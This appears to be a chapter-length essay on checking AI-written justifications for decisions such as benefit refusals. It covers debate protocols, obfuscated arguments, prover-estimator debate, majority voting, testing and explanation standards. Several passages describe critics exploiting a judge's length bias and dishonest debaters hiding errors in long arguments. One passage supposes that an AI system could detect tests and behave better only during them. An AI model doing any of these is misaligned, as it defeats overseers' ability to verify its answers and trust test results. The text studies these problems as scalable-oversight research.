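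The critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They acknowledge the limit may prevent a critic from explaining a complicated error, and they think training by debate will probably produce such exploits unless developers restrict the players.

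### Errors that neither side can find

A judge can't infer much from an opponent's failure to find an error if the error is too hard to find. Suppose the agency later claims that it overpaid Nora and produces a 1,000-line calculation. Each line classifies a payment into her bank account as income or as something else, such as a loan from her sister. Exactly one line is wrong. Both sides know from her tax records that the total is too high, but neither knows which line is wrong.

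If the judge checks one line at random, she has a one in a thousand chance of finding the error. She would have to check 500 lines to have an even chance. If she starts out thinking it 50% likely that the calculation contains one error, finding that a line is correct lowers this only to about 49.97%. Nora's side can show her the tax records, but the agency can reply that those must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments and no obvious flaw in either.

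Such arguments are called obfuscated arguments. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that these arguments emerged when people debated physics problems. Barnes and Christiano could construct one for every physics question they were studying, and saw no easy way to tell them from honest arguments. A dishonest debater doesn't need to know where her own argument goes wrong. She can choose a supporting claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then support that claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, she will probably have assumed several false but reasonable-sounding things that she can use to defend her answer.

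Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which. With a small number like 8,633, she could point out that 89 is a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA-2048 trick to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factorising a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. She had no such explanation in the physics debates.

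Honest arguments can be just as long. An expert may recognise an answer from years of experience, but she would have to defend it to a layperson through hundreds of small steps that she never took herself. A dishonest opponent can then say that one of the steps is probably wrong.

Random checks work better on arguments that still hold when a few lines are wrong. If at least 100 of the 1,000 lines would have to be wrong for the agency's conclusion to be wrong, checking 30 random lines would expose a wrong conclusion about 96% of the time.

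### Prover-estimator debate

One response is to require the debaters to write out every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which an honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation, which the original proposal did not guarantee. But writing out every step gives up much of the advantage of debating only a small part of the argument.

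Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the breaking-down but change what the opponent has to do. One side, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

1. The prover breaks the claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each of them.
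3. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a human can judge.

In the last round, the prover's reward before scaling is:

reward = direction × (answer − probability)

The direction is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if "too high" and 0 if "about right". The answer is 1 if the human judges the claim true and 0 if false. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds work similarly, except that the estimator's probabilities for the smaller claims replace the human's answer, so the prover can gain from any inconsistency in the estimator's probabilities. The rewards grow each round, which gives the human's answer the most weight.

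Suppose the agency's model is the prover and splits the 1,000 lines into two halves. Nora's model cannot locate the error, so it gives each half a 50% chance of being correct. If the agency's model challenges the first half's probability as too low, it gains or loses 0.5. It cannot locate the error either, so its average gain is zero. Nora's model can therefore report that the calculation is wrong without finding the wrong line.

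An honest prover can be sure of winning only if she can answer all the smaller claims correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims cast only a small doubt on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. Even if a sixth of all the studies were badly flawed, a majority would still support the drug's effectiveness.

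A calculation is unstable if every line has to be right. If each of 1,000 lines has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are right. The procedure may therefore reject a correct calculation if it has no better support. The agency could make its case more stable by showing, for example, that Nora's bank, her employer and the tax office all arrive at the same total. A dishonest prover gains nothing from an unstable argument, because the guarantee against wrong answers doesn't depend on stability.

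That guarantee requires the estimator to use more computation than the prover, and the extra amount depends heavily on q, the number of parts the prover divides a claim into each round. The bound in the proof contains the factor 2³ᵠ, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to divide claims into very few parts at a time.

A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected a faulty definition of stability that had made its main theorem wrong. The theorem describes which strategies are advantageous, but whether training would lead real language models to adopt them is an empirical question.

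### Several independent opinions

Batson also mentions asking a model the same question a hundred times and taking its most frequent answer, which he says greatly improved models' results in mathematics. He and his interviewer discuss applying this to courts, where several AI judges could decide even a traffic case.

If five judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the probability that at least three are right is:

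10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

Seven such judges would reach a correct majority about 87% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy if each judge is usually wrong. Five judges who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only 32% of the time.

The calculation assumes that errors are random, as Batson points out. A model can be 70% accurate because it answers every question correctly in 70% of its runs, or because it always gets the same 70% of questions right and the rest wrong. Taking a majority vote among its runs helps only in the first case. Real models are probably somewhere in between. If all five judges share the same opinion in half of the cases and decide independently in the other half, their majority is right 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 84% of the time, or about 77%.

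Carro and colleagues tested panels of model judges, telling some judges in each panel to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. Increasing the panel size from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion made them conform. In panels of three, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer in 25.8% of cases and a wrong one in 17.7%. Requiring the panel to agree made this worse. In panels where most judges had started from the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% during the discussion.

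Seven judges drawn from five different models did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different personalities, so they can't tell whether the mix of models caused the better result.

After a debate, majority votes among human judges were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. Carro and colleagues call these the most accurate procedures for people. But individuals were right 61.3% of the time after the same debates, so a simple majority vote added only about one percentage point. Letting people discuss the debate first did not help.

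An agency that wants independent opinions should use models from different developers and have each one answer without access to the others' answers. Models trained on much the same texts may still make the same mistakes, and the agency can measure how often this happens by testing them on cases with known answers.

### What the procedures cost

Each procedure supports one or two premises of the argument for relying on justifications and leaves the others as they were:

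| Procedure | Main costs | Premise it supports |
|---|---|---|
| **Reruns with a fact changed** | About 1,100 runs to test ten facts 100 times each, and somebody who knows which facts to test | The check covers what matters, including hidden influences |
| **Decision from a written account** | A second model, and a person who compares the account with the file | The check covers what matters, because it limits what can reach the decider |
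| **Debate or a single critique** | A critic that is better than the judge at finding errors, and the judge's time | The checker can tell good reasons from bad ones, and can follow a long argument one step at a time |
| **Prover-estimator debate** | Extra computation for the estimator, and the rejection of some correct answers | The same two premises as debate, even when nobody can find the error |
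| **Independent opinions** | Several models or people with different weaknesses | The checker can tell good reasons from bad ones, because random mistakes cancel out |

Computer time is usually cheaper than a caseworker's time, so a benefits agency could afford reruns for every refusal. It could add one critique from a different developer's model, and keep full debates and panels of people for claims still in dispute.

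## Testing and track record as a basis for trust

The benefits agency could avoid much of this work by testing the system instead of reading its reasons. The agency would run the system on past claims whose correct results it already knows, and adopt it if it makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers do.

The philosopher Alex John London defended this approach for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know the relevant causes fairly completely. Medical knowledge is much patchier, so the theory that explains why a treatment works often has weaker support than the finding that it does.

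Relying on such theories has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Their colleagues understood and accepted this reason, but clinical trials later showed that it was wrong.

London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models "a lethal prejudice". He wants regulators to approve an AI system for particular tasks, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would first have to compare the system with current practice in trials that measure patient outcomes, and hospitals would keep checking its accuracy afterwards.

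In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) make a similar argument about paracetamol, which people trust because of clinical trials and the institutions behind them. They add that understanding a system can reduce trust in it. In their example, a simple, transparent program allocates donated organs fairly, except that it lowers a patient's chances if she drives a red sports car. Anyone who learned this would trust the program less. But they would be right to, and a test on a few hundred patients could easily miss the flaw, so the example also shows why understanding is useful.

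### What an error-free test shows

Suppose a system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives approximately:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A system that fails more than about once in 1,000 trials has less than a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. A test of 3,000 trials with no failures therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about one in 1,000. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed for the same claim to about 4,700. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

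A failure rate just under one in 1,000 would still mean nearly 200 failures a year at an agency that decides 200,000 claims annually. The result also applies only to cases like those in the test. If 1% of claimants care for a disabled relative, a random sample of 3,000 claims will include about 30 from that group. Thirty trials without a failure are evidence only that the group's failure rate is below about one in ten.

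### Reasons to want explanations as well

A system may meet new kinds of cases after testing. London discusses a neural network, studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they had asthma. The ratings were accurate for the hospital records because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved lives. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed less care would have endangered those patients. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that let them see and adjust the weight it gave to asthma.

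London replies that the network's ratings were correct as predictions under standard care, and that nobody should use them for a different decision without first testing them for that decision. This is a good rule, but following it requires somebody to notice that the decision is different, and seeing what a model relies on can help with that.

A justification can give sound reasons that are not the ones the system used, like the letter that cited income when the applicant's postcode had triggered her refusal. Such a justification would not have revealed how the network treated asthma, but it could still help a doctor assess one unusual patient if the doctor could check its reasons.

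Checking each output can protect against rare but serious failures. If a system recommends a fatal dose once in 100,000 prescriptions, a test of 3,000 prescriptions has a 97% chance of missing the problem. A pharmacist who checks every dose against the patient's weight and the published maximum can catch the error without knowing its cause.

Some systems may behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. If an AI system can distinguish tests from real use, 3,000 trials without a failure put no limit on its failure rate in real use. Checking the justifications of real outputs avoids this problem, although it catches only faults that show up in the output or its reasons. The agency could also redo a random sample of real decisions by hand.

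Finally, the person affected may want to contest the decision. She can dispute a justification, even an unfaithful one, by showing that its income figure is wrong or that it misapplies a rule, whereas a 99.9% accuracy rate gives her nothing to dispute. Babic and colleagues compare this to American appeals, in which judges look for legal errors and ask whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover the judge's true motives. But an unfaithful justification won't help an applicant prove discrimination or tell her what to change before she applies again.

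### Whether AI should have to explain more than people do

A loan officer may not know why he distrusted an applicant, and the experiments on judges suggest that written opinions leave out some of what influenced the judges' decisions. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) concludes that it is usually unfair to demand more transparency from AI than from people. It criticises a House of Lords committee that wanted to delay the use of neural networks in decisions with a substantial impact on people's lives until the networks could provide full explanations of their decisions, a standard that human decision-makers could not meet either.

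Zerilli and colleagues' positive proposal draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining a thing's behaviour by its physical make-up, by the design that makes its parts work together, and by its beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday because she wants to save money for a house, that is a good explanation, and a record of her brain activity would be useless to her friends. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of AI decisions at a similar level. For example, an insurer might tell a driver that she would have qualified for its cheapest tier if 10% or less of her driving had been at night.

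They would set the standard of transparency by what is at stake in a decision, whether a person or an AI makes it. Parole decisions would need regular independent reviews, while certification might be enough for a system that recommends films. Their main exception is that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because those advantages would be the reason for using it. A research team described in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, argues nearly the opposite, that stricter transparency rules for algorithms that outperform people could harm society, presumably by keeping those algorithms out of use.

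*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends a double standard. It cites the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor had sent the aircraft's automatic stability system a wrong reading of the plane's angle, and the system pushed the nose down. An explanation in terms of beliefs and desires would be that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That explanation is accurate but doesn't reveal the design mistake, which was relying so heavily on one sensor.

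Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that the workings of a brain can matter too, as when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But people can inspect and change an algorithm far more easily than a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes people more responsible for what the algorithm does. They therefore hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency by default, though serious enough drawbacks can override it.

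They also doubt that every system has reasons that anyone could put into ordinary words. In their example, a network that recognises dogs in pictures relies on a combination of pixel values such as:

x₁⁷ × (1 ÷ x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this formula. They conclude that people must fall back on explaining the network's design. But someone can know the exact formula without understanding why it indicates a dog, so more access to the network may not produce an explanation that a checker can use.

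The argument from control is more persuasive. A lender can run a counterfactual test on its system at little cost, and if the system discriminates, the lender can correct it for every future applicant. It seems reasonable to require lenders to test their systems this way, even though they cannot run the same test on a loan officer.

The driver and the crash investigator also need different explanations, so a law could require both. The public agency or company would still have to answer for the decision. Verfassungsblog, a German site on constitutional law, has published an argument for keeping the human standard of explanation in administrative decisions, partly because the agency remains fully responsible and people can question it in ordinary language.

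### Judges who are unsure what they ought to do

Even a judge who knows her own reasons may not give the kind of explanation that people demand of machines. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?* (*Arizona State Law Journal*), calls this kind of explanation an "aligned explanation", meaning that the reasons it gives both justify the decision and produced it. Cox argues that judges will often fail to provide one when they are uncertain what they ought to do and respond rationally to that uncertainty.

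For example, a judge might have to decide whether to delay an eviction by a month. She thinks there is a 60% chance that she ought to enforce the lease strictly and a 40% chance that she ought to consider the family's hardship. Delay would be a small wrong on the first view, say 1 on some scale, and immediate eviction would be a serious wrong on the second, say 10. The expected wrong is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she grants the delay and 0.4 × 10 = 4 if she refuses it, so she grants it. If she then cites hardship in her opinion to justify the delay, she relies on a view she thinks is probably mistaken. She could write about her doubts instead, but that would give later courts a less definite rule to follow.

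Cox concludes that the demand for an aligned explanation gives no reason to prefer human judges. She does not think this settles the matter in favour of machines. Their supporters usually argue that people are entitled only to the better decision, whoever makes it, but this assumes that somebody knows which decision is better. The designers of a self-driving car could be unsure which manoeuvre it should choose even if it could predict exactly whom each one would injure.

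This is also a problem for testing, because the agency can count mistakes only if it has the right answers. If its staff don't know how much weight hardship should get, 3,000 trials without a failure show only that the system agrees with whoever wrote the answers. Building in one objective also imposes a disputed choice on every later case. Cox thinks that may be appropriate for cars, where there is no time to deliberate, but she suggests that courts may exist partly to confront hard questions as they arise.

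### Explanation as a search for shared knowledge

In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue that explanation can fail even if both sides are honest, willing and able to communicate perfectly. They treat explanation as a search for something the listener already knows. An engineer explaining a medical AI system that combines many decision trees might succeed by comparing it to getting several second opinions. If he starts with the mathematics instead, the consultation may end before he thinks of the comparison.

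In their model, the explainer's knowledge is a network of N concepts, including the one to explain. The listener shares K of them. The explainer tries one concept at a time and succeeds on reaching one that the listener shares. Every concept connects to every other, which makes the search as easy as possible, and the average number of tries is:

average number of tries = N ÷ (K + 1)

With 300 concepts, this is 100 tries if they share two concepts, 30 if they share nine, and 10 if they share 29. Sharing a few more concepts therefore helps most when they start with very few in common.

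Neither side knows how many concepts they share, and each failed try suggests that they share fewer than they had hoped. If they start by treating every amount of overlap as equally likely, the chance that the next try succeeds is 1/2 before any failures, 1/3 after one, 1/4 after two and 1/5 after three. Suppose a successful explanation is worth 10 units of effort and each try takes 2. The fourth try then has an expected value of 10 × 1/5 = 2, no more than the effort it takes, so they may as well stop after three. But if they share 29 of the 300 concepts, three tries will miss all 29 about 74% of the time.

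People who are confident that they have a lot in common keep trying for longer. Greater expertise can make matters worse, because an explainer who knows more but shares the same number of concepts with the listener has more unhelpful concepts to try.

Truong and colleagues conclude that people may always have to accept some AI outputs on trust. They consider trust inferior to explanation, since someone who accepts a result on trust cannot adapt it or pass it on with understanding. They also fear that people will come to trust a language model because of its convincing but false explanations, and will then ask for fewer explanations. They recommend that AI systems build verifiable track records in particular fields, as calculators have done, and think this may favour specialised systems.

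The word "inevitable" in their title is stronger than their model supports. The model assumes that the explainer searches for common ground without knowing where it lies, but a real listener can say what she already knows. A language model can also offer ten comparisons in a few seconds, although the listener still needs time to consider them. If an answer comes with a certificate, a user can confirm the answer without such an explanation.

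Calculators could earn their reputation because people can check sums by other means, which is not always possible for decisions on benefit claims.
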